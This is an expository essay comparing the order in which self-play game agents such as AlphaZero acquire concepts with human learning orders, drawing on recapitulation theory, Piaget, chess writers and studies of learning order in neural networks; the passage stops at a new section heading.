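# Whether self-play agents learn in the order humans do

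## Self-play training and how learning order is measured

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against current or past copies of itself. The program starts with random moves and has no human games to copy. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s. The best-known later examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017, and AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Such a program passes through every level from beginner to champion, and people who know the games often find its progress familiar. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, writes that AlphaGo Zero's progress from simple to advanced corner openings reminds Go players of when they discovered the same openings themselves.

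Whether self-play agents learn in the order humans do depends first on which human order one means. The individual order is the sequence in which one learner usually picks up skills and concepts. The historical order is the sequence in which the whole community of players discovered or adopted ideas. The Berlin defence in chess shows how much the two can differ. It is one of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez, an old and popular opening. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) recount in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that players long thought it slightly worse than the usual reply. It became very popular only after Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, championed it at the top level. The Berlin therefore comes very late in the historical order, but a child who takes up chess today can meet it in a first book on openings, before learning endgame techniques that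 masters worked out in the eighteenth century.

Historical and individual order also rest on different kinds of evidence. Historical order comes from game records, such as the 87,000 professional Go games over 300 years described in Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019). The evidence for individual order is mostly remarks by people who know the game. McGrath and colleagues say that simple piece values are among the first things a chess beginner learns. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the ladder, a forced zigzag capturing sequence that can run across the whole Go board, is often a beginner's first tactic. Both remarks are plausible, but neither is a measurement of beginners, and teachers decide part of the order in which beginners learn.

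### The training loop

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position s and gives two outputs, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write as

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, which start at random values. The policy p gives a probability for each possible move. The value v estimates the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.

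Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. It performs a fixed number of simulations: 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero, 800 in the chess runs that McGrath and colleagues studied. Each simulation walks down a tree of moves from the current position, and at every branch it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far below that move. U is a bonus for exploration:

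U = c_puct × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the policy's probability for the move, and the constant c_puct sets how widely the search explores. The bonus is large for moves with high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as visits increase. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages the result into the value of every move along the path.

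After the search, each move's share of the visits becomes its search probability, π. If 600 of 800 simulations began with the same move, its π is 0.75, even if the policy had given it only 0.2. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, that π usually selects much stronger moves than p does. The policy learns from this difference.

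The program then plays whole games, choosing both sides' moves from π. For roughly the first 30 moves, it samples moves in proportion to their visits so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search so that even very unlikely moves may be tried. When a game ends, the rules determine its result, z.

Each position goes into storage with its π and its z. Training draws positions from recent games and adjusts θ to reduce the loss

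l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.64; if the player lost, it is 1.44. The term −πᵀ log p is the cross-entropy, which multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of its policy probability, adds up the results and changes the sign. It is smallest when p equals π, so minimising it moves the policy towards the search probabilities. The term c‖θ‖² penalises large parameters, which keeps the network from fitting the quirks of particular games. In AlphaGo Zero, the constant c is 0.0001.

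The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, which yields better targets for the next round of training. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest parameters. Neither program's loss includes human games or named concepts. Observers apply labels such as "ladder" and "king safety" after training is finished.

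Observers can do this because the programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at given points in training. AlphaGo Zero saved one every 1,000 steps, where each step adjusted θ once using a batch of 2,048 positions. Observers can run new tests on a checkpoint at any time, but they can't retest a human player at an earlier stage of learning.

The usual measure of a checkpoint's strength is its Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point difference means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Ratings based only on games between versions of one program turn out unrealistically high, so the AlphaGo Zero team tied its scale to matches that earlier AlphaGo versions had played against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Elo does not measure what a player knows, so two players with the same rating may have quite different gaps in their knowledge.

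### Four ways to date a concept

The simplest way to date a concept is to find its first appearance in the training games. Silver and colleagues did this for five joseki, the standard corner sequences of professional Go, counting rotated and reflected versions as the same. This method works only for concepts with a recognisable shape on the board, so it cannot date "influence". It can also give a date that is too early, because AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, with deliberate randomness in its moves, and a short sequence can turn up by accident. Frequency is a better guide, and the same paper shows which corner sequences were the most common at different stages. At 10 hours the most common one was still weak. The date can also be too late, because a player who sees that a tactic will fail does not start it, and the knowledge leaves no trace in the game.

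Researchers can construct test positions rather than wait for them to come up in play. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, built a test set for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One of their nine concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. Either cell would join the pair, so if the opponent takes one, the owner takes the other. For each concept that, like the bridge, helps a player, they made 100 boards on which an agent wins if it finds the expected replies and loses otherwise. They ran the tests on 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-type agent. Tian and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, assembled a similar set of difficult ladder positions.

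Such a test doesn't show conclusively whether an agent has learned a concept. Lovering and colleagues concede that all their winning boards also fit a more general description, "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain", so an agent might pass without the particular concept. An agent can also fail because it has no reason to use the concept. A dead cell in Hex cannot affect the result whoever fills it, so good players leave it alone. The fully trained agent still wasted moves in about a quarter of the dead-cell tests, perhaps because a wasted move makes no difference once the game is decided.

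A linear probe is a simple model used to test whether a concept can be predicted from a network's internal activity. McGrath and colleagues took the 16,384 numbers that one layer of the chess network produces for a position, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict, for example, a score for king safety. They checked the fit on 30,000 positions not used in the fitting. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. They repeated this for every layer at many checkpoints with the same positions, so a rise in r² reflects a change in the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) applies the idea to Go by freezing a trained network, adding a small extra output and training only that output to predict whether a ladder escapes.

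Probes can date a concept too early. The network may contain the information without using it to choose moves, or the probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept. Some concepts are also easy to read from the board itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the network's input and on random targets, while Lovering and colleagues ran theirs on boards with the cells shuffled and counted only the gain over that baseline. For Hex ladders the gain was small, perhaps because ladders lie along the edge and take few forms. A linear probe can also date a concept too late, since it misses information that the network encodes nonlinearly. Researchers have no agreed score at which a concept counts as present, so they have to choose a threshold to date it.

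Expert judgement doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. McGrath and colleagues gave Kramnik 100 games from each of three pairings of chess checkpoints: 16,000 training steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. He described the differences before seeing any probe results and noted, among other things, that the 16,000-step version valued pieces only crudely. This method is the closest to how a coach would assess a pupil. But it can only place a change within a wide interval of training, and here it relies on one person, who will mostly notice things that human chess players already have names for. A weakness that both checkpoints share may never show in their games, because neither exploits it.

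### The network alone and the network with search

Researchers who use tests or games must also decide whether to evaluate the network with search or the raw network, which chooses moves by its policy alone. The raw network is far weaker. In the final AlphaGo Zero, it had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search.

In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that the agent with search began to pass the tests before the policy alone did. The first improvements in the tests also came before those in the probes, counting a rise of 5% over the starting level as the first improvement. The training loop offers a natural explanation: search finds the winning reply by looking ahead, the reply enters π, and the network learns it over later steps. This order was not inevitable, because the value output could have learned the concept first and steered the search towards it.

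A single training run therefore gives at least two dates for when a concept is learned. McGrath and colleagues studied the chess network without search because they wanted to examine the "intuitive" side of play. Human players use both intuition and calculation, so neither date is obviously the right one to compare with a human's.

### Comparing two orders

Once each concept has a date, the dates give a ranking, and rankings are easier to compare than durations. AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and a professional's training takes years, but both have a first concept and a last one. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau). It takes every pair of concepts and asks whether both learners acquired them in the same order:

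τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones.

The following example is hypothetical. Its agent is based on Silver and colleagues' finding that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training. Life-and-death concerns whether a group of stones can avoid capture, and territory is the area a player surrounds. Ko is a position where the players could keep recapturing single stones forever if the rules allowed it.

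| Concept | Place in human order | Place in agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing stones | 1 | 1 |
| Ladders | 2 | 5 |
| Life-and-death | 3 | 2 |
| Territory | 4 | 3 |
| Ko | 5 | 4 |

Five concepts make ten pairs. Three pairs are reversed (ladders with life-and-death, with territory and with ko) and the other seven agree, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. This apparent moderate agreement is weak evidence because, with only five concepts, 29 of the 120 possible orders agree with the human one at least this well, so a random order would do so about a quarter of the time.

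Even for the same agent, τ also depends heavily on how the list divides the game into concepts. If the list splits ladders into two concepts, reading a ladder and placing a stone to break one, and the agent learns both last, six of 15 pairs are reversed and τ falls to 0.2. If the list instead splits capturing into three concepts, all of which both learners learn early, only three of 21 pairs are reversed and τ is 0.71. If the list leaves out ladders, τ is 1.

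Real concept lists have this problem. McGrath and colleagues took their chess concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, many of them about pawn structure. A single τ computed over that list would depend heavily on the pawn concepts.

Ties also complicate the measurement. In the Hex study, simple and complex concepts developed in parallel, with no obvious order. If the agent in the table had learned life-and-death, territory and ko at the same checkpoint, the three pairs they form would count as neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the human order, and τ would drop from 0.4 to 0.1 even though the agent still learned ladders last.

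## Recapitulation theory from Haeckel to Piaget

A rank correlation can show that two learners acquired concepts in a similar order, but not why. The best-known theory of why one sequence of development would match another is recapitulation, the claim from nineteenth-century embryology that an embryo repeats the evolution of its ancestors. Philosophers and psychologists later made similar claims about children and the history of knowledge, and chess writers about players and the history of chess.

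### Embryos and their ancestors

The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel gave recapitulation its most famous form in the 1860s. His biogenetic law was that ontogeny (the development of an individual organism) recapitulates phylogeny (the evolution of its lineage). In *The Evolution of Man*, Haeckel followed the human embryo from a single cell to a hollow ball of cells, then through forms he compared to a lancelet (a small sea animal without a skull), a fish, an amphibian and finally an ape. He treated each form as evidence about an ancestor. Because the human egg is a single cell, for instance, he concluded that our first ancestor was a single-celled creature something like an amoeba.

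According to historians at the University of Cambridge, Haeckel taught that embryos repeat the most important changes their adult ancestors passed through. He wrote that "phylogenesis is the mechanical cause of ontogenesis," meaning that organisms inherit their ancestors' course of development and that adaptation modifies it.

Heredity makes embryos repeat their ancestors' forms only if evolution adds new steps to the end of development and shortens the earlier stages. Suppose an ancestor's development ends at form A. If its descendants evolve form B by adding a step after A, their embryos must pass through A to reach B. If later descendants add C in the same way, their embryos must pass through both A and B. The earlier stages must get shorter because each addition would otherwise make development longer. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called these two requirements terminal addition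 and condensation in *Ontogeny and Phylogeny* (1977), his history and critique of the theory.

Haeckel expected the repetition to be imperfect. If the ancestral forms ran from A to Z, he wrote, an embryo might show only A, B, D, F, H, K and M, and Greek letters might replace some of the Roman ones. He attributed the differences to cenogenesis, his term for changes that adapt the embryo to its own conditions of life. The placenta is one of his examples. Cenogenesis could also shift a stage to a different time. These allowances make the law hard to test, because a missing, altered or displaced stage can be attributed to cenogenesis. It can be tested only where fossils or comparisons between living animals independently establish the ancestral series.

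Karl Ernst von Baer had explained the same resemblances differently in 1828, in a rebuttal of an earlier version of recapitulation by the anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel. He argued that development runs from the general to the specific. A chick embryo is recognisable first as a vertebrate, then as a bird, and only later as a chicken. Early human and chick embryos look alike because both have features that all vertebrates share, and they become less alike as each acquires the features of its own kind. On this account, an embryo can resemble the embryos of other animals, but it never passes through their adult forms.

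Human and fish embryos both develop a series of arches in the throat. In fish, some of these go on to support gills, while in humans they form parts of the jaw, middle ear and larynx. If Haeckel was right, a human embryo should at some point have the structures of an adult fish. It never does, and neither does a frog embryo, as *Ernst Haeckel and the Biogenetic Law*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, points out. Von Baer's account fits this much better, but it also needs correcting, because embryos within a phylum, one of the main divisions of the animal kingdom, resemble each other most in the middle of development and differ more at the start.

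Gould concluded that recapitulation has some limited value for comparing related species but is not a general phenomenon. Changes in the timing of development can produce the opposite result. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, keeps its larval gills as a breeding adult, so the adult resembles the young of its ancestors. Gould also argued that counterexamples alone did not discredit Haeckel's law, since biologists had always known of exceptions. Genetics removed the law's theoretical basis by showing that mutations can affect any stage of development, which left no reason to expect new features to arrive mainly at the end. A recapitulation claim therefore depends on the proposed mechanism at least as much as on the resemblances.

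### Children and the history of knowledge

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer applied the parallel to education several years before Haeckel published his law. In "Intellectual Education", one of the *Essays on Education and Kindred Subjects*, Spencer argued that knowledge must follow the same course in a child as it did in the human race. He credited the idea to the French philosopher Auguste Comte and gave two arguments for it, either of which he thought sufficient.

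He argued from inheritance that if humanity mastered the kinds of knowledge in a certain order, every child would inherit an aptitude for learning them in that order, even if the order was otherwise arbitrary. But the argument requires the effects of learning to pass biologically from parents to children, and what parents learn does not rewrite the genes they pass on.

The argument from subject matter does not depend on inheritance. Spencer reasoned that the relation between the mind and the things it studies left humanity only one route to its present knowledge. Since a child's mind stands in the same relation to the same things, he concluded, it must take the same route. This is a better argument, but humanity has only one history, and the fact that people reached an idea by one route does not show that no other route exists.

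Spencer also concluded that teachers should tell children as little as possible and lead them to discover as much as possible. A pupil taught this way would be more like a self-play agent than most real pupils are.

The American psychologist G. Stanley Hall made recapitulation a theory of child development as a whole. In *Adolescence* (1904), he interpreted children's play as a rehearsal of their ancestors' activities. He explained this by inheritance, so his theory shares the weakness of Haeckel's and Spencer's biological arguments.

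Teachers can follow the historical order without accepting any biological theory, and some mathematicians have urged them to. In 1962, at least 65 mathematicians in the United States and Canada signed a memorandum in *The American Mathematical Monthly* that included a "genetic principle", which held that students should retrace the main lines of the subject's history. Edward Begle, who led a large American curriculum project, objected that the principle would require children to calculate with Egyptian, Babylonian, Greek and Roman numerals before they learned the far more efficient place-value system. It would also keep algebra out of a first course in geometry. Begle's examples are stronger objections to repeating history in detail than to following its broad outline. They also show that later learners can skip a stage once someone has found a better method.

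The idea is still popular. *Conceptions for Relating the Evolution of Mathematical concepts to Mathematics Learning* describes a growing number of "genetic" approaches that relate the history of mathematics to how people learn it. Critics have questioned the readings of history behind such parallels and the assumption that the concepts are universal. The comparison is difficult partly because historians of mathematics mostly study experts, while education researchers study learners. Games present the same problem, since their historical records consist largely of games between masters.

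*How children, under instruction, develop mathematical understanding* sets out the view that children acquire all but the most elementary mathematics through teaching and other social interaction. If so, the curriculum partly determines the order in which children learn mathematics, and that order could match history simply because the curriculum's writers followed history.

### What Piaget thought was shared

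The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tried to explain scientific knowledge by studying how it develops, a project he called genetic epistemology ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes). In the lectures *Genetic Epistemology* (1968), he proposed as his "fundamental hypothesis" that progress in the logical organisation of knowledge parallels the psychological processes that form it. Piaget said that the most obvious thing to study was the thinking of prehistoric humans, but nobody can observe it. He therefore turned, as biologists do, to ontogeny, the development of the individual, since there are "children all around us".

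In *Genetic Epistemology and Piaget's Philosophy of Science*, Tsou (2006) traces Piaget's hypothesis to Haeckel but distinguishes the two, because Piaget's parallel concerns the mechanisms by which lower forms of knowledge give way to higher ones, not the content of that knowledge. Piaget and the physicist Rolando Garcia developed this idea in *Psychogenesis and the History of Science*, published in French in 1983, and proposed two shared mechanisms.

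The more general mechanism is equilibration. A learner fits new information into existing ideas (assimilation) and changes those ideas when the information won't fit (accommodation). For example, a young child may believe that pouring water into a taller glass makes more of it. Pouring the water back gives the original amount, which conflicts with the belief, and the child eventually learns that the quantity stays the same. Piaget and Garcia thought that science advances in a similar way, with each new theory absorbing the one it replaces and solving more problems.

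The other mechanism is a sequence of three phases, which they named intra, inter and trans. Tsou illustrates it with their history of geometry:

| Phase | What thinkers attend to | History of geometry | Stage in the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra | Properties of single objects | Euclid's study of figures | Pre-operational, ages 4–5 |
| Inter | Relations and transformations between objects | Descartes's analytic geometry, then projective geometry | Concrete operational, ages 7–10 |
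| Trans | Whole structures that organise the transformations | Felix Klein's Erlangen programme | Formal operational, from age 11 |

The last two columns match only in form. An eight-year-old who understands that daffodils are a kind of flower is relating classes to one another, as projective geometers related figures, but doesn't know any projective geometry.

Piaget's own examples show how far the order in which children grasp ideas can differ from the order in which mathematicians developed them. He found that small children have the roots of one-to-one correspondence, the pairing of each item in one set with an item in another. He also pointed to its use in trade in early societies. Georg Cantor built his theory of infinite numbers on it much later, in the late nineteenth century. In geometry, Piaget argued that children grasp topological relations, such as whether one thing is inside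 another, before Euclidean measurement, but mathematicians developed topology more than two thousand years after Euclid.

Saying that two learners share a mechanism is thus a much weaker claim than saying they acquire concepts in the same order. Both could progress by equilibration and still acquire the concepts in exactly opposite orders, giving a Kendall's τ of −1. The three phases do commit Piaget and Garcia to an order, but it is flexible because the two also divide the phases into sub-levels such as "trans–intra". With enough sub-levels, a historian can fit many different sequences into the scheme. AlphaZero's training loop could arguably count as a form of equilibration too, since the network changes when its outputs disagree with the search and the game results, but this would be true whether the network learned ladders first or last.

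### Réti and Euwe on the growth of a chess player

Two leading chess writers said that a player's growth parallels the history of chess. Richard Réti, a Czechoslovak master who died in 1929, wrote that "in general" the "chess mind" had evolved "in a way quite similar" to the individual player, who only goes through the process faster (quoted in full in Exeter Chess Club's *Chess style*, 1994). Max Euwe, world champion from 1935 to 1937, wrote in *The Development of Chess Style* that a player's development "runs parallel with that of chess itself", and concluded that studying the game's history has great practical value.

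These sentences are observations by experienced players. They include no data on beginners, contain no explanation of the cause, and don't mention embryos. The philosopher James Rachels adds the comparison with embryos in *Chess As Art*, where he also states Réti's view more strictly than Réti did, as a belief that chess understanding "must parallel" the evolution of the game. Rachels notes that biologists have discarded the embryo theory, and he defends Réti's idea mainly as a good way to organise a chess book.

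In *On the Origin of Good Moves* (2020), the Dutch chess author Willy Hendriks quotes Réti and Euwe along with a similar remark by Garry Kasparov, and doubts that the parallel is worth much. He mainly disputes the accepted history, in which "romantic" players attacked at all costs until Wilhelm Steinitz discovered the laws of positional play around the 1880s. Positional play means building up small, lasting advantages such as a better pawn structure. Adolf Anderssen, supposedly a typical romantic, beat Daniel Harrwitz in 1848 by exploiting weak pawns and placing a knight on a strong square against a poor bishop. François-André Philidor had called pawns the soul of chess a century earlier. The Exeter Chess Club's history credits Philidor with describing isolated, backward and doubled pawns in 1749, but says he had no lasting influence on the play of his time.

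So the historical order depends on whether a historian dates an idea by its first appearance or by its general adoption. Positional play first appeared in the eighteenth century but was not generally adopted until the late nineteenth, after decades of romantic attacks. Researchers who date a concept in self-play games must also choose between first appearance and frequency.

Coaches can also create the parallel that Euwe described. A chess teacher writing in *White to move* (2013) cites Euwe's idea as one reason for teaching young players with games from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Pupils who study old games first will tend to meet ideas in historical order, even if they would have discovered them in a different order on their own.

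### What a claim about self-play must specify

Anyone who claims that a self-play agent recapitulates human learning has to specify which human order they mean and, if they mean the historical order, how they date it. For example, an agent that learned positional play after tactics would fit the usual account, which credits positional play to Steinitz, but would not fit a chronology that includes Philidor's earlier work on it.

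The claim must also specify how finely it divides development into stages. "Tactics before positional play" has only two stages, so a random order would match it half the time. A coarse match also can't distinguish recapitulation from von Baer's alternative. If human players and agents both begin with crude, general knowledge and refine it, they could agree on the broad outline but learn the finer distinctions in quite different orders.

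Haeckel thought heredity caused an individual's development to repeat its ancestors' history. In human learners, teaching can cause a similar repetition by passing on the community's ideas in a chosen order. Neither cause applies to an agent such as AlphaZero, which inherits nothing from human players. If it learns in the same order as they do, some common cause must have acted on both separately.

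Spencer's argument from subject matter is of this kind, with the game in place of the natural world. The rules of chess are the same for a child and a network, and they may make some ideas useless without others. For instance, a player can't judge a sacrifice without some sense of what the pieces are worth. A cause like this would produce a match only where the game constrains the order of learning. It gives no reason to expect an agent to repeat changes of fashion among masters, and AlphaZero does not repeat the history of chess openings.

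## Three views of what fixes the order of learning

If the rules of chess make some ideas useless without others, every learner should learn those ideas in roughly the same order. McGrath and colleagues ask whether such a "natural progression of knowledge" is a property of the game, a matter of chance, or both. A rival view is that the order depends mainly on the learner: how it perceives the board, how far it looks ahead, which games it learns from and what it is rewarded for. A sceptic could reject the question, arguing that almost any learner goes from easy to hard and that people choose which concepts to compare.

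### The game fixes the order

Some knowledge has prerequisites. For example, a Go player who doesn't understand ladders can't deliberately place a stone to break one. But prerequisites leave much of the order undetermined. Even if three of five concepts form a chain in which each requires the one before, 20 of the 120 possible orders remain.

McGrath and colleagues find it plausible that a chess learner would understand what the pieces are worth before understanding that mobile pieces are an advantage. Their network did begin to use material first. But the rules of chess don't prevent a player from learning about mobility first. If the game makes learning about material first more likely, it must do so in some other way, perhaps because material decides more games.

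Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how the structure of what there is to learn can set an order without any prerequisites. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can move or fly. The prediction is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x identifies the item and W₁ and W₂ are two layers of adjustable weights. Training changes both layers to reduce the squared error.

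The mathematics splits the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, a step known as singular value decomposition. Each pattern corresponds to a distinction, such as animals from plants or birds from fish. Its singular value, s, measures how much of the data the distinction accounts for. If the weights start out small and random, the time the network needs to learn a distinction is roughly

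t = (T / s) × ln(s / ε)

T is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples, and ε is the distinction's small initial strength. With ε = 0.01, a distinction with singular value s = 4 takes about 1.5T to learn, and one with s = 1 takes about 4.6T. In data with a family-tree structure, broader distinctions have larger singular values, so the network learns them before narrower ones, the same general-to-specific order that von Baer described in embryos.

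Saxe and colleagues point out that children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, with long plateaus and sudden reorganisations. Children hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, for instance that worms have bones. Similarly, the network for a while increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned to separate animals from plants but not yet birds from fish.

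By analogy, any learner should learn a concept early if it affects the result of many games, and late if it matters only in rare endgames. The analogy is imperfect because this network learns from a fixed set of examples, while a self-play agent's examples change as it improves.

A year later, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, measured learning order in full-sized networks. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies started from different random weights and saw the images in different orders. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly. They averaged each image's shares over all epochs to get its "accessibility". An image that every copy gets wrong for the first 10 of 100 epochs and right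 after that scores 0.9.

The accessibility scores from two groups of 13 copies had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, a different design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet learned, then learned others. Networks trained on separate random portions of a dataset also shared a learning order.

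Hacohen and colleagues found no real dataset on which networks failed to share an order, but they could construct artificial ones. When 100 networks learned to separate points from two heavily overlapping clouds, each learned the points in its own order. The shared order also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, which forced the networks to memorise them. Standard training therefore produces a common order only when the data has some structure for the networks to find, and games such as chess and Go have plenty of it.

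Chance can decide which move an agent learns to prefer when neither option is clearly better. Four runs of AlphaZero that differed only in their random seeds split evenly between two replies to the Ruy Lopez that McGrath and colleagues regard as about equally good.

### The learner fixes the order

The networks that Hacohen and colleagues compared differed in design, but they all learned by making small corrections to many layers of weights. The researchers also tried AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones, on a smaller image collection. Most of the images AdaBoost learned were ones the networks also learned, but the correlation between the two orders was only 0.35, so the data alone didn't fix the order. When AdaBoost received features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, it became much more accurate and the correlation fell to 0.05.

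Removing one layer of weights changes the order of learning in Saxe and colleagues' mathematical model. A single-layer network can represent everything the two-layer network can, but its learning time is T × ln(s / ε). The two distinctions in the example above now take 6.0T and 4.6T, so the broad one is no longer learned first. The single-layer network also never passes through a false belief like the one in the salmon example. If the human pattern comes from layered learning, a learner without layers could master the same material without showing that pattern.

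Search is another feature of the learner that could affect the order. Kramnik noticed that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skills before positional ones. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the search. Early in training, the policy gives nearly equal probability to every move, so a fixed number of simulations covers many moves but doesn't look far ahead. As the network learns to discard bad moves, the search goes deeper, and positional play depends on that depth. Human beginners may also learn tactics first, but they don't run AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move, so the same order could have a different cause.

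The most direct comparison between people and learning algorithms comes from the Game of Hidden Rules, a puzzle that researchers at the University of Wisconsin designed for the purpose. The player must clear a six-by-six board by moving coloured shapes into four corner buckets. A hidden rule determines which moves are allowed, and the player has to work out the rule by seeing whether the game accepts or rejects each move.

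In *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023) began with four rules. Pieces had to go to the nearest bucket, to a bucket that depended on their shape, alternately to two opposite buckets, or to the buckets in clockwise order. A random move has a one-in-four chance of success under each rule. About 25 people recruited online tried each rule. The researchers also ran two learning algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE, 50 times per rule. DQN estimates how good each move is, while REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of moves directly. Both started from random weights.

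For both algorithms, the nearest-bucket rule was easiest, followed by alternation, then clockwise order, and the shape rule was clearly hardest. Every difference was statistically significant. Among the people, the only significant difference across the six pairs of rules was that alternation was harder than the nearest bucket. With so few people per rule, the study could easily have missed smaller differences, so it doesn't show that people found the rules equally hard.

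The contrast was sharper in a second experiment, where Pulick and colleagues loosened the rules, for example by accepting any bucket on every other move of the clockwise sequence. The algorithms found every loosened rule easier than the original, but people found all three loosened sequence rules harder, even though random moves succeed more often under them. The researchers suggest that people reason partly by elimination, and a looser rule gives them fewer rejections to reason from. Whatever the reason, no single ranking by difficulty can fit both people and the algorithms. But these rankings compare separate tasks, and nobody learned all the rules in sequence, so the rankings bear on learning order only if learners generally learn easier things earlier.

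Pulick and colleagues traced the difficulty of the shape rule to how their algorithms received the board. The input had a separate set of yes-or-no entries for each cell, so a star in one corner shared no entries with a star in another. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring the difficulty of rules on a common scale for people and machines, and introduced an input that lists the pieces, each with its colour, shape and coordinates. A follow-up, *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reported results for the same algorithm trained on 18 rules with each kind of input. The table gives the median, over five runs, of the number of boards the algorithm played before its average error rate over ten boards fell to 25%.

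| Rule | Input by board cell | Input as a list of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece to the nearest bucket | 14 | 33 |
| Pieces in reading order, to any bucket | 62 | 74 |
| Each colour to its own bucket | 426 | 17 |
| Buckets in clockwise order | 3,592 | 53 |
| Colours in a fixed order, to any bucket | 17,353 | 2,114 |

The colour rule takes about 30 times as long to learn as the nearest-bucket rule when the input is given by cell, but about half as long when the input is a list of pieces. Over all 18 rules, the rankings from the two formats have a Kendall's τ of about 0.4, which is only moderate agreement even though the algorithm is the same. The input may not be the only cause, because the agent also chose from 144 possible moves in one format and 36 in the other. A reversal this large is unlikely to be noise, although Mathew and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and did only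 five runs per rule.

The same study also has evidence that some knowledge builds on other knowledge. Agents that had already learned all the components of a compound rule, such as matching colours to buckets in clockwise order, learned the compound rule faster. Training on unrelated rules helped less or hindered learning. But agents could learn the compound rule from scratch, so learning the components first was helpful but not necessary.

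### The comparison is too loose to test

Sceptics first question the definition of "easy". If an easy concept is one that learners acquire early, then learners go from easy to hard by definition. Even with an independent definition, almost any two learners will learn the easiest concepts before the hardest. Everyone learns to capture an undefended queen before learning to win a difficult rook endgame, so a list with enough pairs like this will show a match between any two learners that improve at all.

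Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) showed in *Trivial or impossible* how strongly such extremes can affect a comparison. They tested 11 image-recognition models, chosen to be as different as possible, on ImageNet. Nearly all the models were right on 46.0% of the images, and nearly all were wrong on another 11.5%. Only the remaining 42.5% could show much about how the models differed.

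Meding and colleagues measured agreement between models with κ (kappa), which is 1 if two models get exactly the same images right and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Two models that are each right 70% of the time would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 58% of images by chance. With a κ of 0.7, they agree on about 87%. Variants of a single network had a κ of around 0.7 on the full set. When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell sharply for both the variants and the 11 different models, in many cases to nearly zero.

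When Meding and colleagues showed people one trivial and one impossible image, they correctly picked the one that networks found easier 81.4% of the time. On the images in between, even two networks often agree no more than chance predicts. The high correlations that Hacohen and colleagues found may come partly from agreement on the trivial and impossible images, since those correlations cover all the images.

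The hidden-rule rankings also no longer agree much once the hardest rules are removed. The same four rules are hardest with both kinds of input, and all four require the player to take colours or shapes in a fixed order. Without them, Kendall's τ drops from about 0.4 to 0.09 for the remaining 14 rules.

The sceptic can also object to the choice of concepts. McGrath and colleagues call their own reliance on Stockfish 8 "in itself arbitrary". A list of human concepts can show when a network acquired each one, but it leaves out anything the network learned that people have no name for. The human order is uncertain too, because it depends on whether the test involves telling things apart or naming them. Saxe and colleagues note that very young children separate broad categories first, but people learn names fastest at a middle level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin".

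These are good reasons to distrust a match between coarse stages, but some comparisons can still be tested because agreement isn't guaranteed. AdaBoost and the neural networks both improved with training, yet they learned the images in different orders. Loosening a sequence rule made it harder for people but easier for algorithms.

### Where the views make different predictions

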